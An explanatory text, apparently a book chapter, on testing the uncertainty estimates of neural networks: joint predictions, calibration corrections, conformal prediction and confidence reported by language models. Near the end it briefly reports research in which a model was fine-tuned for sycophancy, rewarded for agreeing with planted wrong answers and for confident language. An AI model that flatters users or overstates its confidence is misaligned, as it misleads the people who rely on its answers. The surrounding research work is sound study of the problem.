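Accurate predictions of single outcomes do not guarantee good decisions when the reward depends on several outcomes. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves this with an example in which τ outcomes are either all +1 or all −1, with equal chance. The player bets +1 or −1 on each outcome, and the reward is 1 minus the square of the average of bet times outcome. With ten outcomes, betting +1 on five and −1 on the other five always earns 1. A model that gives each outcome the correct probability but treats the outcomes as independent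 predicts an average reward of 0.9 for every set of bets. Choosing by its predictions is therefore no better than choosing at random, which earns 0.9 on average. With two outcomes, choosing at random earns 0.5 on average.

In a more natural example from Wen and colleagues, a service recommends two films to a customer whose taste it doesn't know. Half the customers love film A and hate film B, and the other half feel the opposite. Films C and D each have a 62% chance of pleasing a random customer. If the service ranks the films individually, it recommends C and D, and about 13% of customers like neither. If it recommends A and B, nearly everyone likes one of them.

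For repeated decisions, Wen and colleagues analyse a version of Thompson sampling, a method that draws one plausible version of the world from the model's beliefs and takes the action that would be best in it. With K actions that each succeed or fail, the total regret over T rounds is at most

√(KT log K / 2) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) T

provided that, in every round, the model's joint prediction of τ future outcomes for all the actions has an expected excess log loss of at most ε. This is a demanding condition. With ten actions, the term K/√(2τ) falls below 0.1 per round only if τ is above 5,000. The theorem therefore supports the general idea but does not show that a good score on ten predictions is enough.

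### Tied on one prediction, apart on ten

The Neural Testbed evaluates joint predictions on artificial problems whose true probabilities are known. To make a problem, the software creates a network with random weights, two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units. It draws random inputs, uses the network to calculate the probability of each of two classes, and draws labels from those probabilities. The method being tested then trains on 1 to 1,000 of these examples and predicts the labels of new ones. The software repeats this for many random networks and three levels of noise.

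The last two columns below give the extra log loss compared with a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Dropout switches off random hidden units and averages the results. A hypermodel generates a network's weights from a random input. Prior functions are fixed random networks, and each network in the ensemble has one added to its output.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Extra loss, one prediction | Extra loss, ten predictions |
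|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

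The methods are nearly tied on single predictions, but on joint predictions of ten, the best has about 30% less extra loss than a single network. Anyone who chose a method by expected calibration error (ECE) would pick the single network, which is among the worst at joint prediction. Stochastic-gradient sampling performs best but needs orders of magnitude more computation than the next-best methods.

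Prior functions help because they keep the networks different where there is no data. Each network learns to cancel its fixed random part near the training examples, but elsewhere the random parts remain and the networks disagree. The networks in an ordinary deep ensemble were too similar. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) also treats prior functions as a key part of its design, since the usual training loss only encourages lower epistemic uncertainty near the training data.

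However, the comparison favors the ensemble with prior functions, because Osband and colleagues drew its fixed networks from the same distribution as the networks that generated the data. A hospital has no such source of realistic random functions, so it should expect a smaller benefit.

Osband and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict the quality of decisions. They ran 50,000 rounds of Thompson sampling, with 1,000 possible actions, for every method except stochastic-gradient sampling, which was too slow. Methods with a better score on ten predictions had much lower regret, but the score on single predictions had no significant relation to regret. This evidence matters because the theorems alone guarantee very little here. The single network's loss on ten predictions is 0.42 above that of the best method, and for a κ of 0.42 the theorems guarantee only that the shortfall is at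 most 0.92 out of 1.

### Why random test points fail

Joint log loss is informative only if some of the outcomes are related. Suppose a bag holds a million coins, each with its own unknown bias, and the tester tosses ten coins drawn at random with replacement. The chance that any coin comes up twice is about 1 in 22,000, so a model that treats repeated tosses of the same coin as unrelated will almost always get the same score as one that accounts for their relationship perfectly.

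Photographs have the same problem because two random ones usually have little in common. Osband, Wen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with logistic regression in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022). With five or more input dimensions, the scores of the best possible model and one that always answered 1/2 differed by less than a factor of two, even with 10,000 random test points per batch.

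Osband and colleagues' solution, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and fills a batch of ten by drawing repeatedly from those two. Using only one input would not work, because a model that treated all the coins in a bag as sharing one unknown bias would get a perfect score on repeated tosses of one coin but do badly when the batch mixed two. With dyadic sampling, batches of ten were enough to identify the best logistic model at every input dimension tested. They acknowledge that a model could still do well on pairs of inputs and badly on larger groups.

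The evaluation also covered ten real datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a set of wine ratings. After tuning, the methods again tied on single predictions and differed widely on joint ones. Their average joint scores on the real datasets had a correlation of 0.94 with those on the artificial problems.

Real datasets introduce a bias, though. They usually have one label per image, so every copy of an image in a batch has the same label. Suppose doctors would split evenly on a certain scan. A model that correctly treats each doctor's label as an independent coin flip has a joint log loss of 3.47 on five copies. A model that wrongly predicts all doctors would agree, with either answer equally likely, has a loss of only 0.69. To test for this mistake, the hospital would need several doctors to label the same scans independently.

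Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, had already noticed that points in a random batch are nearly uncorrelated, and that joint scores mostly reflect the quality of the single predictions. They therefore give all the models the same means and variances, so that only the correlations between predictions differ, and score batches of strongly correlated points. On eight regression datasets, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and deep ensembles ranked highest on average, and dropout ranked last despite doing well on ordinary log likelihood.

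The good result for deep ensembles conflicts with results from the Neural Testbed, where they barely improved on a single network. The difference may come from the tasks, since the first study used regression and the Neural Testbed used classification with some extremely small training sets. An operator shouldn't assume that a deep ensemble's joint predictions are good or bad without testing them on the task at hand.

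### Adding an epistemic index

An epistemic neural network takes a second input z in addition to x. This input, called the epistemic index, is a random number or list of numbers. If the network's answer changes with z, that indicates ignorance, as disagreement within an ensemble does. To predict several answers jointly, the network multiplies their probabilities for each z and averages the products over z, as a Bayesian neural network averages over w. A deep ensemble is a special case in which z identifies one network in the ensemble.

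Osband and colleagues designed a version that needs less computation, the epinet. It is a small network that takes z and the last hidden layer of an existing network as input, and adds its output to that network's logits. It has a trainable part and a fixed prior function. On ImageNet, they added an epinet to ResNets they had already trained, without changing the ResNets. The combined model had a much lower joint log loss under dyadic sampling than an ensemble of 100 ResNets, although it was smaller than two ResNets. Adding the epinet hardly changed accuracy or ordinary log loss. The one-label problem applies to this result too, so it is stronger evidence that the epinet recognises related images than that it separates ignorance from randomness.

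### Simulating data with a known answer

Another way to test a posterior is to simulate data from known parameters and check whether the method recovers them, but a single simulation can be misleading. Suppose the true value is 0, the prior and the measurement noise both have variance 1, and one unlucky measurement gives 3. The correct posterior has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.71, so the true value is more than two standard deviations away. A faulty program that set both variances to 10 would give a standard deviation of 2.24 and appear to work better.

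Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, therefore repeat the simulation many times:

1. Draw parameters from the prior.
2. Simulate a training set from those parameters.
3. Run the method on that training set and draw, say, 99 samples from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the samples are below the true value. For a network, the value could be the logit for a chosen scan.
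5. Repeat, and plot a histogram of the counts.

If the method is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely and the histogram is flat. If the posterior is too narrow, the true value lies above or below most of the samples too often, and the histogram is U-shaped. For a bell-shaped posterior with half the correct standard deviation, about 41% of the counts would fall in the outer tenth of the range. If the posterior is too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle.

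A method that ignores the data and returns the prior also produces a flat histogram, because the true parameters and the samples then come from the same distribution. A flat histogram therefore doesn't prove that the posterior is good. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) show how to detect this failure by also ranking the likelihood that each set of parameters gives to the simulated data. If the method returned the prior, the true parameters would rank high too often, because they generated the data and usually fit it better than random draws from the prior.

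Like bootstrap calibration, the check requires a lot of computation for networks. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations per histogram bar, so 20 bars require 400 training runs. The check tests only the computation. The simulated data obey the model's assumptions by construction, so the check cannot detect that the real data violate them, as *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) also notes.

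Simulation can reveal overconfidence in routinely used methods. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) trained an ensemble of ten networks on 200 examples from a known curve. The ensemble's intervals for the curve contained the true value in fewer than 60% of test cases. An extended version's intervals contained the whole curve but were somewhat too wide. The test used only one curve, so coverage could be quite different on another.

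### Adding data and watching the ignorance shrink

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows. An operator can test this by training on increasingly large subsets of the data and calculating the epistemic part of the entropy split on a fixed set of cases, without knowing the correct answers for those cases. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) reported that epistemic uncertainty fell with more training data and rose on unfamiliar images, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same.

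Later experiments were less reassuring, because epistemic uncertainty did not always fall as training data increased. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) tested ensembles of ten 18-layer ResNets trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. With a thousand images or more, epistemic uncertainty fell as expected. Below that, it rose as images were added, so it was lowest in the ensembles trained on the least data, where it should have been highest. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also found that epistemic uncertainty did not fall steadily with more data. Training each network in an ensemble to favour a different class restored the expected pattern, but this was shown only in small fully connected networks.

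A model's uncertainty can sometimes rise with more data even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and an observer is 90% sure that it favours heads. If the first toss is tails, Bayes' rule makes the two possibilities equally likely, so the observer becomes more uncertain about the coin. Uncertainty is expected to fall only on average over possible datasets, so the hospital should train on several random subsets of each size. Even a steady fall does not show that the uncertainty is right, because a posterior that counts every scan ten times also narrows as the training set grows.

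### Do the parameters matter?

Some researchers see no point in studying uncertainty about weights. *Uncertainty for Neural Networks, and Other Large Complicated Models*, a page of research notes updated in February 2026, covers only predictions, because "all parameters are nuisance parameters" in such applications. There are good reasons for this view. Individual weights have no fixed meaning, and the epinet makes good joint predictions without any distribution over the weights of the main network. A more accurate parameter posterior does not ensure better predictions, as the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results on corrupted images showed.

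But the objection is right only if "predictions" includes joint ones. The two coins have the same prediction for any single toss, yet a player who ignores the difference between them gets 2.25 fewer heads on average in ten tosses. Wen and colleagues show that, under certain regularity conditions, as the number of inputs grows, a model's joint predictions eventually determine its whole distribution over possible relations between inputs and outcomes. Different weights that produce the same relation count as one. An operator can therefore assess the model's uncertainty from its joint predictions without examining its weights.

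Joint information can matter even to an operator who cares only about single predictions, if the model keeps learning in use. Wen and colleagues consider a system that updates itself after each case and does not keep the old data. To make nearly optimal single predictions later, it must retain nearly all the information in past data about the joint distribution of future outcomes. After one toss of the unknown coin, the predicted probability of heads should change to 0 or 1, but a system that had stored only the probability of 1/2 would lack the information to make that change.

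## Correcting the outputs and checking them under changed conditions

If a network's probabilities are wrong, an operator can correct its outputs without retraining it or revising its parameter posterior. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and conformal prediction all work this way. Each method learns its correction from held-out cases with known answers, so it can fail when the cases in deployment differ from those.

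### Dividing the logits by one number

With an output temperature T, the probability of class k becomes

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

A T above 1 softens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the trained network on held-out cases and save the logits.
2. Find the T that gives the lowest average log loss on those cases.
3. Divide the logits of every new case by that T.

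Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling can be done without the logits. Raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 1 has the same effect as dividing the logits by T. A hospital can therefore correct a network even if its supplier discloses only probabilities.

At the best T, the average log loss on the held-out cases equals the loss that the corrected probabilities imply, but some of those probabilities can still be wrong. Suppose a two-class network gives all its held-out answers a probability of 99.5%, and 97% of them are right. The best T is 1.52, which turns 99.5% into 97%. The same T would turn 80% into 71%, even if the network's 80% answers were already right 80% of the time.

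Fitting T on a small held-out set can make overconfidence worse. If the network makes no mistakes on the set, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the corrected network gives every answer a probability of 100%. A network that is right on 97% of scans has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding any T below 1, although this would leave an underconfident network uncorrected.

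Dividing the logits by T never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear correction of the logits leaves every predicted class unchanged. But using the same T for every input limits what the method can correct. Suppose a classifier trained only on cats, dogs and toads gives logits of 4, 2 and 0 for a picture of a cat, and 5, 1 and 0 for a picture of a truck. Whatever the value of T, it assigns "cat" a higher probability for the truck than for the cat.

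| Picture | T | Cat | Dog | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Cat | 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Truck | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Truck | 2 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in both answers, but the classifier still gives "cat" a higher confidence for the truck picture than for the cat picture. A temperature of about 6.5 would lower the confidence for the truck picture to 0.50, but it would also lower it for the cat picture to 0.44. With three or more classes, changing the temperature can sometimes reverse which of two pictures gets the higher confidence. Whether it does depends only on how their logits are spread, not on whether either picture resembles the training data.

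### Replacing probabilities with observed frequencies

Isotonic regression, which did well in the hate-speech experiments described earlier, corrects probabilities without assuming that a single number can correct them all. It sorts the held-out cases by stated probability and fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the outcomes. Wherever a group of cases has a higher stated probability than the neighbouring group but a lower observed frequency, the method merges the two groups and uses their combined frequency.

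| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Share right | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 200 | 170 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 184 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The staircase is perfectly calibrated by construction on the cases used to fit it, but only approximately calibrated on new cases from the same source, and its highest step is often the least reliable. If the 50 most confident held-out answers are all right, the method gives similar answers a probability of 100%, even though 50 right answers in a row would happen about 5% of the time if the true rate were 94%. A hospital with a threshold of 0.99 would need about 300 right answers in a row to rule out a lower true rate with 95% confidence.

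The extra flexibility therefore needs more data. Guo and colleagues had 5,000 held-out CIFAR-100 images for 100 classes. Isotonic regression reduced the 110-layer ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 4.99%, while an output temperature reduced it to 1.26%. A still more flexible correction, which adjusts about 10,000 numbers, raised the ECE to 25.49%. Isotonic regression did better than an output temperature on the two-class and five-class versions of a film-review dataset.

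With more than two classes, the usual approach is to fit one rising step function per class and rescale the results so they add up to 1. This can change the predicted class, so the hospital has to measure accuracy again.

Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, object that such corrections treat all predictions alike, so they can't pick out the confident mistakes. Their method also uses each image's similarity to held-out images to guess which predictions are wrong. It applies isotonic regression to the predictions that are probably right and flattens the others towards an even split between the classes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 this produced fewer confident mistakes, with an ECE comparable to that of ordinary isotonic regression. But some of the flattened predictions will be right, and the network will be underconfident about them.

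### Sets that contain the right answer

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers. Suppose the hospital's network chooses between "healthy", "infection" and "tumour", and the hospital wants the set to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, which is called 90% coverage.

1. Hold out 99 scans. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so a high score means a bad prediction.
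2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. In general, for n scans and an allowed error rate α, take the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new scan, include every answer whose score would be no higher than this limit.

If the limit is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. A scan with probabilities of 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03 gets the set "healthy or infection", and one with 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 gets "healthy" alone.

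The method works because the new scan's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the limit. This holds even if the network's probabilities are badly miscalibrated. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, define as every ordering of the held-out and new cases being equally likely. Scans from a new machine would generally violate it. Higher coverage targets need more held-out scans, with at least 99 needed for 99% coverage.

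The 90% is an average over scans and over possible held-out sets. Marques and Berenson cite a proof that no method can use a finite dataset to guarantee coverage for each individual input, unless it includes every possible answer.

A hospital could easily mistake average coverage for the accuracy of one-answer sets. Suppose that, of 1,000 scans, 500 get a set with one answer, which is right for 405 of them, and 500 get a set with two answers, which includes the right one for 495. Coverage is 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the right answer. But if the hospital files every scan with a one-answer set, 19% of the filed answers will be wrong. If each mistake costs 100, filing these scans will cost 19 per scan on average, compared with 1 for asking the doctor.

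### Corrupted images

Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, validation and test data came from the same distribution. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested models on data from a different distribution. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, fitted output temperatures on uncorrupted images, then applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. They also trained a network to predict clicks on advertisements and replaced a growing share of its input categories with random ones.

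The table gives the ECE across all altered versions of each dataset.

| Dataset | | Uncorrected network | Output temperature | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advertisements | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
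| | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

The output temperature still helped on the corrupted images, though much less than on ordinary ones, and it did harm on the advertisements. Ensembles were much better calibrated on corrupted images, and most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't have the same effect, so the ensemble's greater size probably doesn't explain its advantage. On the advertisements, however, the ensemble's ECE was no better than the uncorrected network's.

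These results are from 2019, and Hekler and colleagues found that some newer image networks are underconfident on ordinary images. Fitting an output temperature to such a network would give a T below 1, which sharpens the probabilities. The sharpened probabilities would suit ordinary images but would probably be overconfident on corrupted ones.

### Newer tests in particular applications

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test these repairs in robots and vehicles. Each covers one or a few systems, so they show how a repair can fail but not how often.

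In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues studied two networks for search-and-rescue robots. One classified patches of terrain. The other, a version of the image model YOLO, labelled individual pixels when its confidence was high enough. The researchers fitted the corrections on simulated images of a disaster arena and tested them on photographs of a physical copy.

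| ECE on photographs | Terrain classifier | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.403 | 0.035 |
| Output temperature | 0.067 | 0.642 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.071 | 0.248 |

Both corrections worked well for the terrain classifier, which was about equally overconfident in simulation and in the photographs. YOLO was right on only 54% of the simulated pixels it labelled and was badly overconfident about them, so the best T was about 19. On the photographs it was right on 98.5% of the pixels it labelled, but the same T reduced its average confidence to roughly 34%.

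YOLO's low uncorrected error, an ECE of 0.035, is also misleading because it covers only the pixels that YOLO labelled. These made up just 1% of the pixels in the photographs, down from 6% in simulation. A robot that relied on this figure might treat the unlabelled ground as safe. Argüello Ron and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a network's calibration together with the share of the input it labels.

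Conformal prediction met its coverage guarantee for the terrain classifier, but the prediction sets were useless because every one contained all five classes. The classifier gave almost all the probability to one class, whether or not that class was right. The score added up the probabilities from the most likely class down to the right one, so it was practically 1 for 87% of the held-out patches, and the limit was therefore 1 as well. Reweighting the held-out patches to resemble the photographs didn't help.

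An adaptive version, which raises or lowers the limit after each outcome, covered 90.7% of the photographed patches at a target of 90%, with an average of 3.5 classes per set. But it needs the correct answer after every prediction, and a robot in a collapsed building can seldom get it.

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) trained networks to predict from camera images whether a vehicle would still be safe a given number of frames later. They chose among seven corrections, including an output temperature and isotonic regression. In a simulated racing game, with 60,000 samples for fitting the correction, the ECE at the longest horizon was below 0.05 for all eight designs. On small physical cars, for which they had labelled just over 10,000 images in total, the correction lowered that ECE from 0.20–0.33 to 0.03–0.24. Correction was evidently less dependable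 on the physical cars, perhaps because there was less data.

Mao and colleagues also used conformal prediction to put limits on the remaining calibration error. With a target of 95%, the limits held 96 to 98.5% of the time. For the racing game, the average limit was about nine percentage points either way, which is too wide for a decision with a threshold of 0.99. The limits also applied to the average of a group of predictions rather than to each one.

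Those tests used data similar to the calibration data. On strongly distorted images, the racing system's safety classifier labeled 53% of unsafe situations as safe, compared with 0.4% on normal images. Adjusting the network to each new image, without labels, reduced this to 7%. The adjustment makes the network's predictions for altered copies of the image consistent and confident, so it could also increase confidence in wrong predictions. Mao and colleagues report error rates for the distorted images but not calibration.

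A correction can also fail without any change in the source of the data. In *Beyond Car Sharing*, Lobato, Achir and Viana (2026) forecast how much spare computing power the cars near a mobile-phone mast would have one second later. They used location records from Beijing taxis and a Bayesian neural network for each of 45 masts. The 95% prediction intervals contained 95.7% of the outcomes, but for intervals at other confidence levels, coverage was up to 17 percentage points too low at masts where the number of cars was stable and up to 24 points too high where it was volatile.

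Lobato and colleagues conclude that one temperature can't calibrate predictions at every degree of volatility. They chose the temperature to suit the 95% interval, but the system used other points of the distribution to decide how much work to accept. An operator should therefore check coverage at the level used for the decision, separately for stable and volatile conditions.

### Calibrated overall, overconfident for a few

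The errors for the masts partly cancel between groups, and the same can happen with patients. Suppose a network gives each of 10,000 answers a 90% probability, and 9,000 of them are right.

| Patients | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9,500 | 8,650 | 91% |
| Children | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

The network is perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident by 20 points for children. As with the blurred scans earlier, a correction that uses only the stated probability can't separate children from adults. Subgroup calibration checks and corrects each group separately, so the children's answers get a probability of 70% and the adults' get 91%.

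Groups often overlap, since a scan may be blurred and also come from a child. Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right in every group on a chosen list, including overlapping ones. For each group G and each stated probability v,

E[y | p(x) = v, x in G] ≈ v

The standard algorithm is simple:

1. For each group and each level of stated probability, compare the stated probability with the observed frequency.
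2. If a gap exceeds the tolerance, shift those predictions by the size of the gap.
3. Check all the groups again, because correcting the children's scans may have upset the blurred ones, and repeat until every gap is within the tolerance.

The process has to end because each shift lowers the Brier score on the data, and the score can't fall below zero. Each reduction equals the share of cases affected times the square of the gap, which for the children is 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002.

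The main difficulty is getting enough data. With 500 children, a measured rate of 70% has a standard error of about two percentage points, but with 50 it is 6.5. If the hospital checks 100 combinations of group and probability, about five will show gaps of more than two standard errors by chance. It should therefore test the corrected network on fresh cases. Multicalibration also doesn't protect groups that aren't on the list.

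Correcting by group also helps when the mix of patients changes. In a children's hospital, the original network would be right only 70% of the time when it reported 90% confidence. The corrected network would remain calibrated, as long as the children and their scans were like those in the held-out data.

Marques and Berenson apply the same idea to conformal prediction. Their simulated robot predicts its next position with a model that suits normal floors but not slippery ones. With one limit for all conditions and a target of 90%, the predicted regions contained the true position 100% of the time on normal floors but only 62 to 72% on slippery ones. On normal floors, the regions were also 40 to 53 times as large as necessary.

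They then sorted the held-out cases into groups by speed, steering and what the robot's camera saw, and set a separate limit for each group. Coverage rose to 91–94% on slippery floors and stayed close to 91% on normal ones. The held-out data came from other simulated maps, so the correction carried over to new places, but it relied on the held-out maps containing slippery floors that looked and behaved like the new ones.

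### Does conformal prediction make a parameter posterior unnecessary?

The research notes *Uncertainty for Neural Networks, and Other Large Complicated Models*, which treat all parameters as nuisances, name conformal prediction as the probable starting point for any real application. There is a good case for this, because its guarantee holds for any network, even a misspecified one, and needs no prior, likelihood weight or posterior temperature, all of which are hard to set. In the earlier example of a Poisson model fitted to geometric data, the model's 99% upper limit of 4 covers only 96.9% of outcomes. With plenty of held-out counts, conformal prediction would set the limit at 6 and cover 99.2%. More data would not correct the model's own limit under Bayes' rule, because it would only narrow the parameter posterior.

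A posterior is worth keeping because an operator can't identify unfamiliar inputs from average coverage. In the earlier regression, where the slope was uncertain and all the data had x equal to 1 or −1, simple conformal 95% intervals would extend about 2 on either side of the prediction at every x. At x = 30 they would cover only 47% of outcomes. If the operator instead divides each error by the standard deviation that the posterior predicts, the interval at x = 30 extends 6.2 on either side and covers 95%. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply there because none of the held-out points were like it, so the coverage depends on the posterior having the right width.

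Conformal sets for single cases also don't show whether a hundred vans have independent faults or share one flaw. To decide whether to file a particular answer, the hospital needs the probability that it is right, and a coverage level doesn't give that.

The two approaches can be combined, so that a posterior widens the intervals for unfamiliar inputs and conformal prediction corrects their overall size. Lobato and colleagues' system similarly combines a posterior with an output temperature. It accepted 95.6% of the tasks offered and typically exceeded the available computing power less than 1% of the time. A posterior can therefore be useful in a decision, but this decision may not have required one, since a conformal lower limit on capacity could have served the same purpose.

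Conformal prediction is enough for an operator who needs only average coverage on cases like the held-out ones, and its guarantee is stronger than any an approximate posterior can offer. An operator who expects unfamiliar inputs also needs a measure of what the network hasn't learned. This needn't be a formal posterior over the weights, since deep ensembles performed best in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on corrupted images.

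## Checking the confidence that language models report

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every possible next token a probability, as a classifier does for its classes. These probabilities describe what the model will write next, but someone who relies on its answer needs the probability that the answer is true.

### Three ways to get a confidence

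Suppose a tester asks a model for the capital of Australia. There are three ways to get a confidence in the answer:

1. Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
2. Ask the same question 20 times, letting the model pick its tokens at random according to their probabilities, and count how many answers agree.
3. Ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number.

For an answer y made of n tokens, the first method gives

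p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability a language model assigns to an answer is the probability of one exact wording. Suppose the model writes "Canberra" 50% of the time, "It's Canberra" 30%, "The capital is Canberra" 10% and "Sydney" 10%. The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.5, although 90% of the answers name Canberra. Long answers tend to have even lower probabilities, since 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each multiply to 0.36. Taking the 20th root corrects for length, but the result is the typical probability of a token, not the chance that a claim is true.

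Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings wouldn't solve the problem either, because a model may give high probability to a misconception that its training text often repeats. Also, when a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens are nearly certain. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the average probability of the answer tokens as the confidence of a model that got 63% of its questions right. The ECE was 0.36, almost the 0.37 it would have been if the model had been certain every time.

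Sampling several answers to the same question lets the reasoning vary, and the tester can group the answers by meaning instead of wording. But 20 samples take 20 runs instead of one, and if the true agreement rate is 80%, the estimate still has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The agreement rate can also be 100% when the answer is wrong, because a model may make the same mistake every time.

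A tester can get a model's stated confidence from a single run, without access to the token probabilities, which many commercial suppliers restrict. Users also see this stated confidence, along with hedges such as "I'm not certain". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence isn't, or the reverse. A tester therefore has to check whichever measure of confidence the system will act on.

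### Deciding which answers are right

The test is the same for all three kinds of confidence. The tester records a confidence for each answer and whether the answer was right, then compares the two. For sampled confidence, the answer is the most common one among the samples, and the confidence is the share of samples that gave it.

A model's confidence is easy to check on multiple-choice questions. The tester reads the probabilities of the tokens A to D and rescales them to add up to 1. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, also added up the probabilities of variants such as "A", "a" and "A.". For free-form answers they used two human graders, who allowed for spelling, synonyms and correct alternatives, and a third who settled disagreements.

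Automatic graders need less labour but can make a model look overconfident when it isn't. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked leading models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of financial documents. The grader sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". On the harder version of the test, 72% of the answers initially marked wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more. After a provisional regrading, that share fell to about 50%.

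Tests of reported confidence also need a rule for scoring refusals. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private questions with four options each, and scored a refusal as a random guess with a confidence of 25%. Leaving refusals out would have improved the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. But this rule is also rather generous, because a model that refused everything would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, better than five of the 15 models achieved.

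Many refusals also had nothing to do with doubt. When questions asked for a particular word in a well-known book, the model cited copyright in most of its refusals. A tester should therefore report the refusal rate separately from calibration on the answered questions. This is probably the best option because free-form questions have no natural guessing rate.

### How post-training changes calibration

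Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, using log loss. Since log loss is a proper scoring rule and a multiple-choice answer is a single token, we might expect the model's probabilities for these answers to be fairly well calibrated. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as users want. Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that its outputs earn higher scores from people or an automatic grader.

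Developers have published less about calibration for models newer than GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine newer model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All the reports included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration measurements.

Research on smaller open models mostly agrees with the GPT-4 result. Moore and colleagues compared 15 pretrained models of 1 to 13 billion weights with versions tuned to follow instructions. Tuning made calibration worse on multiple-choice questions by many of their measures, but it improved some measures on free-form questions, so the GPT-4 result may not apply to every kind of question.

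One suspected cause is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this on the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B. Over 750 training steps, the model received 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and lost 1 for contradicting it, with up to half a point extra for confident language. Sahoo then measured the model's token probabilities on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions.

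| Version | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuned on correct trivia answers | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuned for sycophancy | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% |

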